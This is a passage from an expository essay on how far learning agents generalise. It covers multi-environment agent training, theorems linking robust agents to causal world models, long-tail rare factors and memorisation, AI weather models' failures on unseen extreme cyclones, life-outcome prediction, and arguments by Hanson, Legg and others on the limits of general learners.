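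They then took a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had stopped improving on its original training data, and trained it on all 400 environments. Its average score on six outside tests of mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 percentage points. Training it further on the old data instead added 0.49 points and used over three times as much computing power. This comparison favours the new environments, because the model had little left to learn from the old data and almost any useful new material might have done better.

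Zeng and colleagues had also tried having language models write the environments, but found it hard to ensure clear instructions and reliable answer-checking. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-World*, automated the process and filtered the results. One AI agent searches the web for data on a theme and assembles a database. Another writes software tools for using the database and tests for those tools, and the system keeps only tools that pass more than half their tests. Language models then write tasks, and the system keeps those that a test agent can solve in at least two of five attempts. This produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools. The method comes close to the third part of Clune's proposal, although people still supplied the themes and the overall procedure.

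Dong and colleagues trained models on different numbers of these environments and tested them on four domains from outside benchmarks. The average score rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them. The gains were large from 10 to 100 environments and from 100 to 500, and smaller after that. About half of the total gain came from web search, where the score rose from 7% to 47%. The 18.4% is the original model's score before this training, so part of the gain may come from training with tools at all rather than from the variety of environments.

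Scores in five kinds of real software show how uneven the transfer was. The table compares a model with 14 billion parameters before and after the full training, with GPT-5.2, a much stronger commercial model, for reference:

| Software | Before | After | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postgres (databases) | 9.5% | 38.1% | 66.7% |
| File system | 3.3% | 16.6% | 60.0% |
| GitHub (sharing code) | 4.4% | 4.4% | 47.8% |
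| Notion (notes and documents) | 0.0% | 3.6% | 42.9% |
| Playwright (controlling a web browser) | 0.0% | 4.0% | 40.0% |

Every training environment was built around a database, which may be why performance improved most on the Postgres tasks. GPT-5.2's scores show that the GitHub and Notion tasks are solvable, but the smaller model barely improved on them after training in nearly two thousand environments. It may have lacked relevant practice, or been too small to apply what it had learned.

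There is little evidence on where the gains from adding environments stop. *EnvFactory* (2026) compares training with 50, 75 and 85 environments. It finds that going from 50 to 75 helped more than going from 75 to 85, and attributes this to overlap between later environments and earlier ones. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only ten, so we would expect a smaller gain from the second even without diminishing returns.

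Training on a large number of environments doesn't always test transfer to new ones. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a language model simulates the environment by generating the results of an agent's actions. An agent trained in 4,000 such simulations of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, improved from 65.4 to 69.7 on one test of OpenClaw tasks and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. OpenClaw was new to the simulating model, but the agent had already practised on simulations of it. The result is therefore evidence that a simulator can generalise and that practice in simulation improves performance on the real software.

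### What must an adaptable agent have learned?

Two groups of theorems instead establish what an agent must know if it copes well with many changes. The earlier group concerns changes in the environment. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent which adapts well to enough such changes must have learned an approximate *causal model*, a description of which variables influence which, and how strongly. An agent can use this model to predict what happens when someone changes one of the variables. Correlations are not enough for such predictions. For example, a low barometer reading goes with rain, but pushing the needle down does not make it rain.

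The measure of success is *regret*, the gap between the agent's average payoff and the best achievable one. In outline, the proof shows that one can work out the causal model from what a low-regret agent would do under many different interferences.

For example, suppose an agent decides each day whether to take an umbrella, and earns a point for taking it on a wet day or leaving it on a dry one. It sees no forecast, but it knows how an experimenter is interfering with the weather. The experimenter makes it rain with probability p and otherwise leaves the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is r, the total chance is

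> p + (1 − p) × r

and the best policy is to take the umbrella when this exceeds one half. If the agent starts taking it at p = 37.5%, then r must be 20%. Now the experimenter also fills the sky with clouds, and the agent switches at p = 16.7%. That implies a 40% chance of rain under clouds, so clouds cause rain. On days when the experimenter only holds the barometer needle down, the agent again switches at 37.5%, so the barometer has no effect on rain. An observer can learn all this without ever looking at the weather. An agent that relied on the correlation between the barometer and rain would take the umbrella too often on those days, and its regret would rise.

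For almost all decision problems of this type, the optimal decisions under every mixture of such interferences determine the complete causal model of the variables that affect the payoff, including those the agent cannot observe. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the reconstructed model has small errors and may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions.

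The theorem's assumptions exclude many real cases. The agent's decision must not change the part of the environment that determines its payoff, just as carrying an umbrella does not change the weather. This leaves out most agents that act in several steps, although *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites later work that claims a similar result for them. The agent must also do well under interference with every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned only part of the causal model. The theorem doesn't cover new variables, changes to the agent's goal, or bias in which cases the agent sees. It also assumes that the agent knows what has changed, but this does not weaken the result, because an agent that copes with unannounced changes could also cope with announced ones.

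The follow-up keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can carry out sequences of up to n subgoals. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Then an observer can estimate P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

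> √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The observer asks the agent to choose between incompatible goals, such as making an outcome occur at most 30 times in 100 attempts or more than 30 times. The observer then varies this threshold, and the value at which the agent's choice changes shows roughly how likely the agent implicitly takes the outcome to be.

With P = 50% and δ = 10%, the bound is 10.5 percentage points for sequences of 51 subgoals and 5.3 for sequences of 201. For a rare event with P = 1%, the bound at 51 subgoals is 2.1 points, twice the event's probability, so a capable agent could meet this standard without having learned anything about the event. Reducing the bound to a tenth of the event's probability would take sequences of about 22,000 subgoals.

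This theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent observes them fully, that it can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the assumption of full observation and extends the result to less general agents. Richens and colleagues prove that agents that pursue only immediate outcomes are an exception, because they can be optimal even if their behaviour reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. They also tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which made the guaranteed error bound useless, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents mastered longer sequences.

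Together, the two theorems imply that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. If two variables always change at the same time, an agent can plan for any goal without knowing which causes the other, but it needs that knowledge once someone interferes with one of them. This fits the finding that practice on easy shopping tasks helped greatly with hard ones but little in other environments.

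Neither theorem guarantees that training in many environments will produce a causal model, because both concern agents that already succeed. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data are compatible with several causal models, no agent can learn from the data which model is correct. The theorems also don't apply to an agent like the one that trained in BabyAI and then failed in the shop, because its regret there was high.

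### What happens where environments have little in common?

What a model can learn from one environment depends on the structure in that environment's data, and the benefit of adding another environment depends on what the two share. Suppose a shared rule takes 1,000 examples to learn, and each environment also has local rules that take 100. With 10,000 examples, a model can learn the shared rule and the local rules of 90 environments. If the same examples are spread over 1,000 environments, the model can still learn the shared rule, but it gets only ten examples from each environment, which is too few to learn the local rules.

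In a new environment, this agent needs 100 more examples, while an agent without the shared rule needs 1,100. Training in more environments can't reduce the 100, because the local rules have nothing in common, so variety would help a lot at first and then stop helping. Dong and colleagues' results have roughly this shape, with smaller gains after 500 environments. But gains would also shrink if later environments repeated earlier ones, and the published curves don't show which explanation is right. Developers should look for more unusual environments if the problem is repetition, but if the remaining difficulties are local, they should train the agent in the particular places where it will work.

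Local rules also take up model capacity, and habits from one environment can interfere with performance in another. In the experiments of Xi and colleagues, a model that trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft still scored 86.3 in WebShop, instead of 86.5, and did slightly better in TextCraft than a model trained only there. So these effects can be negligible when there are few environments. But when a model trained in TextCraft went on to BabyAI, its WebShop score fell from 38.3 to 23.0. Order also mattered, as training in BabyAI before SearchQA, instead of after it, raised the score in TextCraft by 15.6 points and in AlfWorld by 10.

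After the main training, Dong and colleagues had an AI agent examine where the model still failed, and the system generated new tasks for those environments. Two rounds of this raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score on database tasks from 29.5% to 36.3% and then to 38.1%. Such targeted practice can teach local rules that general variety leaves out, but only for situations that come up during testing.

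## Why are rare factors hard to learn?

Some circumstances are so rare that they don't come up in training or testing. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula that is usually right predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight. But he has just broken his leg, and anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. His past habits contain no information about the effect of a broken leg, because he has never had one before.

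Human experts can notice such facts, but they can also see exceptions where there are none. Suppose the formula is right 90% of the time in ordinary cases. Overriding it for a real broken leg turns a wrong prediction into a right one, but doing so in an ordinary case lowers the chance of being right from 90% to 10%. An expert therefore gains accuracy only if more than 44% of the supposed exceptions are real.

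*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) compared experts with formulas in 136 studies of medical outcomes and human behaviour. The formulas were clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the experts in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the formula used and more. In one study from 1943, a formula predicted students' grades from an aptitude test and their school marks. Counsellors had this information plus further test results, an eight-page form and an interview with each student, yet they were no more accurate than the formula for women and less accurate for men.

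This tally does not show that rare facts are unimportant. Grove and Meehl counted a study for the expert or the formula only if the difference in accuracy was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. A study in which the expert beat the formula only in the one case in a hundred with a broken leg would have counted as a tie.

### Ten thousand rare factors

Suppose there are 10,000 independent factors that each overturn the usual prediction, and each is present in one case in 100,000. Then 9.5% of cases contain at least one. A learner that studies 100,000 cases meets each factor once on average, but by chance it misses many of them:

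> share of factors never seen = (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 36.8%

That leaves about 3,680 unseen factors. The probability that a new case contains at least one of them is

> 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^3,680 ≈ 3.6%

So in about one of every 28 new cases, even a learner that could master a factor after one example would lack the information it needs.

One example is rarely enough, because each case has many other features that might explain a surprising outcome. After 100,000 cases, another 37% of the factors have appeared exactly once. The learner needs about 1.6 million cases to have a 95% chance of seeing a given factor at least ten times.

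Still, these factors only delay learning. After a million cases, the learner has probably seen each one at least once. The difficulty lasts much longer when some factors are far rarer than others, because there is always another group of factors the learner has not yet seen.

### Estimating the probability of the unseen

In practice nobody knows how many rare factors exist or how common each one is. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, does not require this knowledge. If every case belongs to exactly one kind, then

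> estimated probability that the next case is of a new kind = (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of cases seen)

For example, if a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds and 30 species appear only once in her notes, the chance that her next bird belongs to a species she has not recorded is about 3%.

To see why this works, take a kind with probability p. The chance that it appears exactly once in n cases is n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1). Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by n gives the estimate's average value, the sum of p × (1 − p)^(n−1). Each term in that sum is also the chance that a kind is absent from n − 1 cases and then appears in the next. So the estimate is right on average, whatever the probabilities are, for a learner who has seen n − 1 cases rather than n.

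It also works for the 10,000 factors, although one case can contain several. After 100,000 cases, about 3,680 factors have appeared exactly once, so a new case should contain 0.037 unseen factors on average. This agrees with the 3.6% above, since few cases contain two unseen factors.

The estimate gives the total probability of all unseen kinds, but not what they are or how much harm they would do. It also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones and that the observer can tell the kinds apart. If the records leave out injuries, an evening with a broken leg looks like any other evening, and the count of kinds seen once will miss it.

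### How error falls along a long tail

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, uses the same reasoning to work out how quickly a learner improves with more data. His learner memorises the right answer for every kind of case it meets and fails whenever a new kind appears. If p_i is the frequency of the i-th commonest kind, the expected error after n cases is

> E(n) = sum over all i of p_i × (1 − p_i)^n

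With m equally common kinds, this is roughly e^(−n/m), which halves with every additional 0.69 × m cases. But many real frequencies are far from equal. When Hutter counted the first 20,469 words of a book, more than half of the different words occurred only once. Such frequencies often follow a power law, in which p_i is proportional to i^−(1+a). The smaller a is, the larger the share of the total in the tail.

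The error for a power law follows in three steps. After n cases, the learner has probably met the kinds with a frequency above 1/n. These are the commonest k kinds, where k^−(1+a) is proportional to 1/n, so k is proportional to n^(1/(1+a)). Most of the error comes from the remaining kinds, whose combined frequency is proportional to k^−a. Substituting for k gives

> E(n) is proportional to n^−(a/(1+a))

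To halve the error, the learner must therefore multiply its data by 2^((1+a)/a). The table uses the constants from Hutter's version of the power law:

| a | Error falls as | Data needed to halve the error | Error after 10,000 cases | Error after 1,000,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^−1/2 | 4 times as much | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 0.5 | n^−1/3 | 8 times as much | 5% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | n^−1/11 | 2,048 times as much | 51% | 34% |

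With a = 0.1, cutting the error to a quarter takes over four million times as much data. A learner in such an environment would improve quickly at first, as it met the common kinds, but would hardly improve after that.

Hutter calls his learner "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning, because it cannot use what it knows about one kind of case to answer questions about another. He still believes it captures a true reason why the error of neural networks falls as a power of the amount of data. The formula applies to environments where the kinds of case have nothing in common, and a learner that can generalise between them may do much better.

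### Must a learner memorise single examples?

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argues that ignoring odd cases reduces accuracy when the data have a long tail. The standard advice in statistics is to look for patterns and ignore odd cases, because a model that fits every one of them will also fit errors in the data.

Suppose a learner has to sort images into ten equally common classes. It trains on 50,000 images drawn from 50,000 kinds, where each kind's frequency is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. About 17% of the training images will be the only example of their kind. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 17% of new images will then belong to kinds that were not in the training set. The learner can only guess the class of these images and will be wrong nine times in ten, so even the best learner has an error of about 15%.

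A training set may contain a single photograph of a strange-looking bird that resembles nothing else in the set. If one image in 50,000 shows this kind of bird, another will probably come up, so remembering the label is useful. If the kind is a thousand times rarer, remembering the label is nearly useless. The learner can't tell from one photograph which is true. In Feldman's model, memorising a useless example does little harm, so the best policy is to memorise every such example. A learner that fits none of them has an error about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible.

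The same argument applies to some mislabelled images. If a strange bird is labelled "aeroplane" and nothing else in the data contradicts this, the learner's best guess is still that the label is right. But if the data contains many similar birds labelled correctly, the learner can infer the correct answer from those, and memorising the wrong label may do harm.

Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested this on real networks in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They measured how far a label is memorised by how much more often networks predict it correctly when the example is in their training data. They trained 2,000 networks on random 70% samples of the ImageNet photographs and, for each image, compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it. For about 32% of the images, including the image in training raised the chance of labelling it correctly by at least 30 percentage points.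 Removing all these images from training lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6.

The difference of 0.8 points is modest, but the memorised images contributed more to accuracy than a random group even though they included outliers and mislabelled pictures. Feldman and Zhang also looked for pairs in which one memorised training image clearly improved accuracy on one test image. They found 1,462 such test images, 2.9% of the total, and 1,298 of these depended on a single training image. In most pairs, the two images looked alike. For a set of handwritten digits, where images vary little, memorisation mattered much less, as the theory predicts.

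Some training methods protect privacy by limiting the effect of any one example, which prevents a network from memorising individual labels. Feldman cites an experiment in which such a method lowered accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%. This is indirect evidence that memorisation improves accuracy, but these methods also add noise to training, which may account for some of the drop.

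*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, finds it unclear whether the proofs apply to more typical data sets. Feldman assumes that the kinds are distinct enough that a learner cannot do well on one without seeing an example of it. A learner needs to memorise less when the kinds have more in common.

### A weather model without strong storms

Researchers can test how much different kinds of weather events have in common by removing a rare event from past weather records and checking whether a model trained on the rest can still forecast it. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on FourCastNet, a neural network that learns to forecast global weather from records for 1979 to 2015. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but too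 rare to appear in the record.

The researchers removed from the training data every moment when the air pressure somewhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. This removed about a quarter of the data, including nearly all tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons) of Category 3 and above. For comparison, they trained one version on all the data, another after removing a random quarter that contained no strong cyclones, and others after removing the strong cyclones of a single ocean basin. They trained five networks of each version and tested them on the 20 Category 5 storms of 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

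| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, though too weak |
| A random quarter missing | Fairly good, though too weak |
| No strong cyclones anywhere | Pressure barely fell below 980 hectopascals |
| No strong cyclones in the North Atlantic, or none in the Western Pacific | Storms in that basin intensified, many to well below 970 hectopascals |

The networks that had never seen a strong cyclone failed even when the forecast began with one under way. They predicted that it would weaken towards the strength of the storms in their training data. The random removal shows that having less data did not cause this failure.

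The usual measures of accuracy did not show the problem. These networks predicted ordinary weather, weak cyclones and cyclone paths about as well as networks trained on all the data. Their forecasts of a moderate storm also gave no sign that a devastating one was possible.

The networks could transfer knowledge between ocean basins, but imperfectly. Networks trained without strong storms from the Western Pacific matched the fully trained networks on only 3 of the 13 storms there. Sun and colleagues suggest this was because these networks were trained on fewer strong cyclones.

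Storms outside the tropics did not help at all, although many in the training data had equally low pressure. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a difference in physics. Tropical cyclones get their energy from heat released by condensing water vapour, whereas mid-latitude storms get theirs mainly from temperature contrasts, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two. If this explanation is right, knowledge transfers between places where the same mechanism is at work, and a similar value of one variable is not enough. The results fit the explanation well, though the researchers tested only one model and one kind of extreme event.

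Later AI models forecast cyclones much better. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* introduces a model trained on both global weather and a database of historical cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, it could forecast a day or more further ahead than leading operational models with the same average accuracy. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluates three other recent models on 178 cyclones. The two in operational use outperformed a leading physics-based system, and their advantage was larger near cyclones than across the world as a whole.

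These results are compatible with the removal experiment because the newer models had strong cyclones in their training data. Rarer events remain difficult. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted the paths of cyclones from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on typhoons that suddenly changed direction, such as Khanun in 2023. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* reports a similar weakness for record-breaking weather. Physics-based models have an advantage on such events because their equations also hold for storms that nobody has seen, although chaos limits how far ahead they can forecast.

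### Predicting the course of a life

No known equations describe a human life in this way, so its rare factors are harder to predict. The best algorithm's score of 0.19 for predicting school grades comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020. In the challenge, 160 teams predicted six outcomes at age fifteen, including whether the family had faced eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. The sample was 4,242 children born in 18 American cities. The teams could study the outcomes of 2,121 of them, and the organisers scored the final predictions on 1,591 others. Accuracy was also low for the other five outcomes.

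Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 73 people in forty of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They deliberately chose many children whose grades were far from what the best algorithm had predicted. The main interviewer did not know a child's predicted or actual grades, and so was less tempted to look for a story that fitted them.

They found three sources of irreducible error, the part that no method could remove with the given inputs. The first is events after the last survey, such as the death of Bella's father. The second is facts the survey never asked about. A girl called Lola had a predicted grade average of 3.04 but reported 3.75. While her mother was involved in dangerous illegal activities, an elderly neighbour looked after Lola before school, and her grandparents lent their address so she could attend a better school. The third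 is coarse measurement. Hennessey had a predicted average of 2.71 but reported 1.25. At age nine, she had said that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four answers. They fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police, but the algorithm could not distinguish her from children whose mothers were merely distant.

In the interviews, the factors that mattered differed from family to family. A landlord had built a basement gym for one boy, and a wealthy family from another state had mentored another child. The interviews did not reveal a few extra questions that would have made the predictions much better, as one would expect if grades depend on a long tail of rare factors.

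Adding a question for each factor would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error, which comes from too little data or a poor method. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that with only 1,000 survey items, a simple formula with a term for every item and every pair of items has 500,500 coefficients. The teams had to estimate them from data on 2,121 children. A circumstance that affects one child in 1,000 would appear about twice in such a sample, and one that affects one child in 10,000 would have an 81% chance of not appearing at all.

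The interviews do not show how much of the error comes from rare factors, because Lundberg and colleagues identified sources of error but did not measure how much each contributed. A sample of a million children might have raised the score considerably or hardly at all. Interviewers can also easily find a reason for a bad grade after the fact, and not knowing the grade in advance only partly prevents this.

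Language models might reduce the error from coarse measurement, since a child's own words can contain details that no survey question covers. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports predictions from essays by people born in Britain in 1958 that come close to or exceed those from genetic data or expert assessments. But the people, country and outcomes differ from those in the Fragile Families data, so the study does not show whether a language model would score above 0.19 there. The paper also states that its results may not apply to today's pupils.

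### When can a learner handle what it has never met?

Hutter's and Feldman's models treat each kind of case as separate, but a rare case may consist of familiar parts, as in the broken-leg example. Someone who has never heard of a film-goer with a broken leg will still predict that the man stays at home, because she knows that a broken leg makes walking hard and that going to the cinema involves walking. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised examples can serve as such parts, so that a network which has memorised two rare features separately can handle them when they first occur together.

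The saving can be very large. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) analyses data that rules generate level by level, much as a grammar generates sentences. If each level has v symbols, each symbol can expand in m ways, and there are L levels, the number of examples a learner needs grows as

> v × m^L

With eight symbols, eight expansions for each symbol and three levels, a learner needs 4,096 training examples, apart from a constant factor. If each expansion produces a pair of symbols, the same rules can generate 16.8 million different sequences. A learner that works out the rules can therefore handle nearly all of them without having seen them. Rare rules would still be hard to learn, because a learner cannot build a sequence from a part it has never seen.

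This works only if the parts combine in a regular way. With the 10,000 rare factors, about one case in 200 contains two or more, so 100,000 cases contain only about 500 of the nearly 50 million possible pairs. If the effects add up, a learner that knows each factor's effect can predict the result for any pair. But some factors interact, as when two drugs that are safe alone are dangerous together. If every pair interacted in its own way, nearly every case with two factors would be new to the learner.

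A learner can also use knowledge from a domain where the factor is common. Broken legs are rare in records of cinema visits but not in hospital records, and a language model's training text covers both subjects. The model therefore needs less data from the cinema, possibly none. The cyclone experiment suggests that this transfer works when the same mechanism operates in both domains, as it does for cyclones in two tropical oceans but not for a typhoon and a winter storm.

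Familiar parts and knowledge from elsewhere cannot help if the learner does not know that the factor is present. An algorithm that had learned from other studies how bereavement affects children could have improved its forecast for Bella only if its input had included her father's death. Knowledge from other studies reduces learning error but not irreducible error.

Simulation can supply as many rare cases as needed. Collecting ten examples of nearly every one of the 10,000 factors takes more than 1.6 million ordinary cases, but only 100,000 simulated ones if the simulator can insert any factor. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made rare storms from ordinary ones. They started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and used a weather model to search for small changes in the initial conditions that would turn it towards the US coast, as Hurricane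 Sandy had in 2012. The resulting storm followed a path like Sandy's, with a minimum pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. The method produced similar results for four other Atlantic hurricanes.

Hakim and Agrawal propose such storms as training data, among other uses. Whether they would improve forecasts of real storms depends on how accurate the simulator is under extreme conditions. If the simulator is itself a network trained on ordinary weather, its extreme storms may be wrong in the way that FourCastNet's forecasts were, and a model trained on them would learn the same mistakes. Simulation is therefore most useful where people know the underlying laws well, as in much of physics, and least useful for something like family life.

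Someone also has to think of the factor before a simulator can include it. Hakim and Agrawal knew what to look for because Sandy had already happened. People who use simulations to search for rare AI failures have the same difficulty with failures nobody has imagined yet.

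## Can one learner master many different niches?

A learner can pick up a niche's local rules through practice, as one language-model agent did through targeted training on database tasks. To master thousands of niches, it would have to learn thousands of sets of rules. Robin Hanson thinks there is too much of this detail for any general method to provide a shortcut. Others argue from mathematics or physics that some of it is impossible to learn.

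### Hanson's argument from detail

Scientists often put a noise term in their models for everything the model can't predict. *Irreducible Detail* starts from the premise that this noise won't shrink towards zero as theories improve, because some of our best theories imply that certain details will always take a lot of resources to predict. Hanson gives five examples. The last column of the table builds on a reader's comment on the essay, which distinguished limits inherent in a system from limits that arise because the system adapts to new theories.

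| Field | What general theory can predict | What remains costly to predict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamics | Gross features, such as temperature | The exact state of every molecule | Physics makes precise measurement expensive |
| Finance | The overall distribution of returns | The return on a particular asset | Traders act on forecasts, which moves prices |
| Cryptography | What makes a code look random | The content of a well-encrypted message | Designers choose codes that known methods can't break |
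| Innovation | How much innovation adds to growth | Which inventions will come next | Rivals would already be using any cheap forecast |
| Ecosystems | How broad features vary with the environment | The details of particular species | Species have adapted to many details of one another |

Hanson's second premise is that these fields are typical. The world has many useful generalities, but at every level of abstraction it also has detail that no simple theory captures. In his view, this is true of intelligence too. Human brains are smart mainly because they contain many powerful but only partly general modules, and use many of them for each task. Software also gets smarter mostly by gaining more and better modules, and the architecture that organises them matters less. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that most of the value of tools lies in the more specific ones, and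 that innovation in intelligence should be no different. If he is right, there may be no powerful general theory of intelligence to discover, so no small project could suddenly overtake everyone else by discovering one.

The limits in the table have different consequences for a better learner. Thermodynamics applies equally to every predictor. Limits that come from adaptation depend on who else is predicting. If a share tends to rise on Mondays, traders who notice will buy on Fridays, which pushes up Friday's price until the pattern disappears. A trader with a better method could still profit from a pattern that nobody else had found, at least until others copied the method. Hanson's wording allows for this, because he says only that few people can often have such an ability. Competition therefore limits how long one predictor can stay ahead, but not how good the best predictors can become.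 Ecosystems are different because much of their detail already exists and a learner can observe it, though observing it takes resources.

The inference from a detailed world to a mind made of many specialised tools is weaker. An adult brain could contain many specialised parts even if one general learning process builds most of them. Whether a system counts as general or specialised also depends on whether one looks at the whole or its parts. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) points out that a computer's fixed logic circuits each do one narrow thing, yet together they can in principle perform any computation, so every general capability is a combination of many specialised operations.

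The program that trains a language model is short compared with the billions of parameters it produces, and nobody writes those parameters by hand. Hanson may be right that a capable system contains a vast number of special-purpose parts, but that doesn't mean people must develop each one separately. His economic conclusion still partly holds, because the data and computing power needed to learn so many parts are expensive, which also makes it hard for a small project to overtake everyone else.

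### How long must a universal predictor be?

Shane Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, gave the idea that powerful predictors need many parts a mathematical form. He published the result in 2006, four years before he co-founded the AI company DeepMind. He counts a predictor as having learned a sequence of zeros and ones if it eventually stops making mistakes. His theorem is that, for some constant c,

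> if a predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n bits, its own complexity is at least n − c bits

Like Putnam's argument against computable versions of Solomonoff induction, the proof uses a sequence in which each term is the opposite of what the predictor predicts. A program can generate this sequence using a copy of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor of 10,000 bits therefore fails on some sequence with a complexity of about 10,000 bits, and a predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits must itself be about a million bits long. Legg also shows that learning every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits requires a predictor of at most about n + 2 log₂ n bits, plus a constant. When n is a million, the logarithmic term adds only about 40 bits.

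The theorem seems to support Hanson, but another of Legg's results shows that it rarely matters. One short predictor learns every sequence for which some program can reach the nth digit in fewer than 2^n steps, for all but a finite number of early digits. By the 300th digit, this limit allows more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. Sequences that require a long predictor are therefore practically impossible to compute, and no process that a computer could simulate at a realistic speed would produce them.

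The short predictor is useless in practice. To predict the digit after the hundredth, it runs every program of up to 100 bits for 2^101 steps each, about 6 × 10^60 steps in total. It may also make a huge number of mistakes before it stops making them. For real learners, the obstacle is therefore the time and data they need rather than the length of their program. Legg notes that his proof also works for measures of complexity that include computing time, so a fast predictor fails on some sequence that takes only slightly longer to generate. But that sequence comes from an environment that contains a copy of the predictor and always does the opposite of what it predicts. This is the extreme case of an adaptive limit. Unlike the weather, a poker opponent may come somewhat close to it.

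Legg adds that beyond a complexity of roughly 1,000 bits, nobody can prove that any particular predictor can learn all sequences up to that complexity. He concludes that very general predictors will have to be developed mainly by experiment. People can still test a predictor in the niches where they want to use it.

### A learner smaller than its world

A learner with limited time and memory cannot store everything about a large environment. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton made this the basis of *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to a summary of an earlier talk by Javed in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), the hypothesis is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which cannot represent the best action for every situation. One reason an agent cannot have an exact model, given in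 MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018), is that the agent is part of its own environment, so the model would have to include a complete model of the agent.

Javed and Sutton infer that such an agent should never stop learning, even if the world stays the same. Suppose a courier works in a city of 100 districts, each with its own fixed parking rules, and can remember the rules of only one. She moves to a different district every month, so the rules she needs change, and she takes three days to learn them. If she stops learning after the first district, she knows the right rules 1% of the time. If she learns the new district's rules each time she moves, she knows the right ones 90% of the time.

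Relearning helps only because she stays in each district for a while. If the company sent her to a random district every day, whatever she learned would be no more useful the next day than what it replaced, and she could just as well keep the rules she had. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, acknowledge cases like this, where the best agent of limited capacity can settle on a fixed solution. They want test environments to exclude such cases, and propose two requirements. One is that the best possible agent of a given capacity never stops taking in new information. The other is that extra capacity always helps by a constant factor. If c is the amount of information the agent can retain about its past, then for some fixed k

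> lowest achievable error is proportional to 1 / c^k

With k = 1, halving the error takes twice the capacity, and with k = 0.5 it takes four times the capacity. The error never reaches zero in either case. Kumar and colleagues split it into information the agent had but discarded, which they call forgetting, and information it encountered but failed to take in, which they call implasticity. Only information that would help predict the future counts, so an agent can forget most of its past without increasing its error. Their example environment is Rule 110 with part of the row hidden, so that unseen cells keep affecting the visible ones. Deeper networks predicted it better, roughly in line with the formula. These requirements describe what a good simulator should be like, but don't establish that the real world meets them.

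*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) puts the agent inside the world it learns about, which removes the need to choose a capacity limit. The world is like Conway's Game of Life, where simple local rules can carry out any computation. The agent is a finite pattern within it, so the world is always larger than the agent. The paper proves that an agent whose goal is "interactivity" does worse if it stops learning. Interactivity is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but becomes predictable given its past. In the version used for learning agents, the score is the improvement in prediction that comes from continuing to learn, so an agent whose predictions stop changing scores zero by definition. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an agent with an ordinary goal, such as delivering parcels,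 must keep learning.

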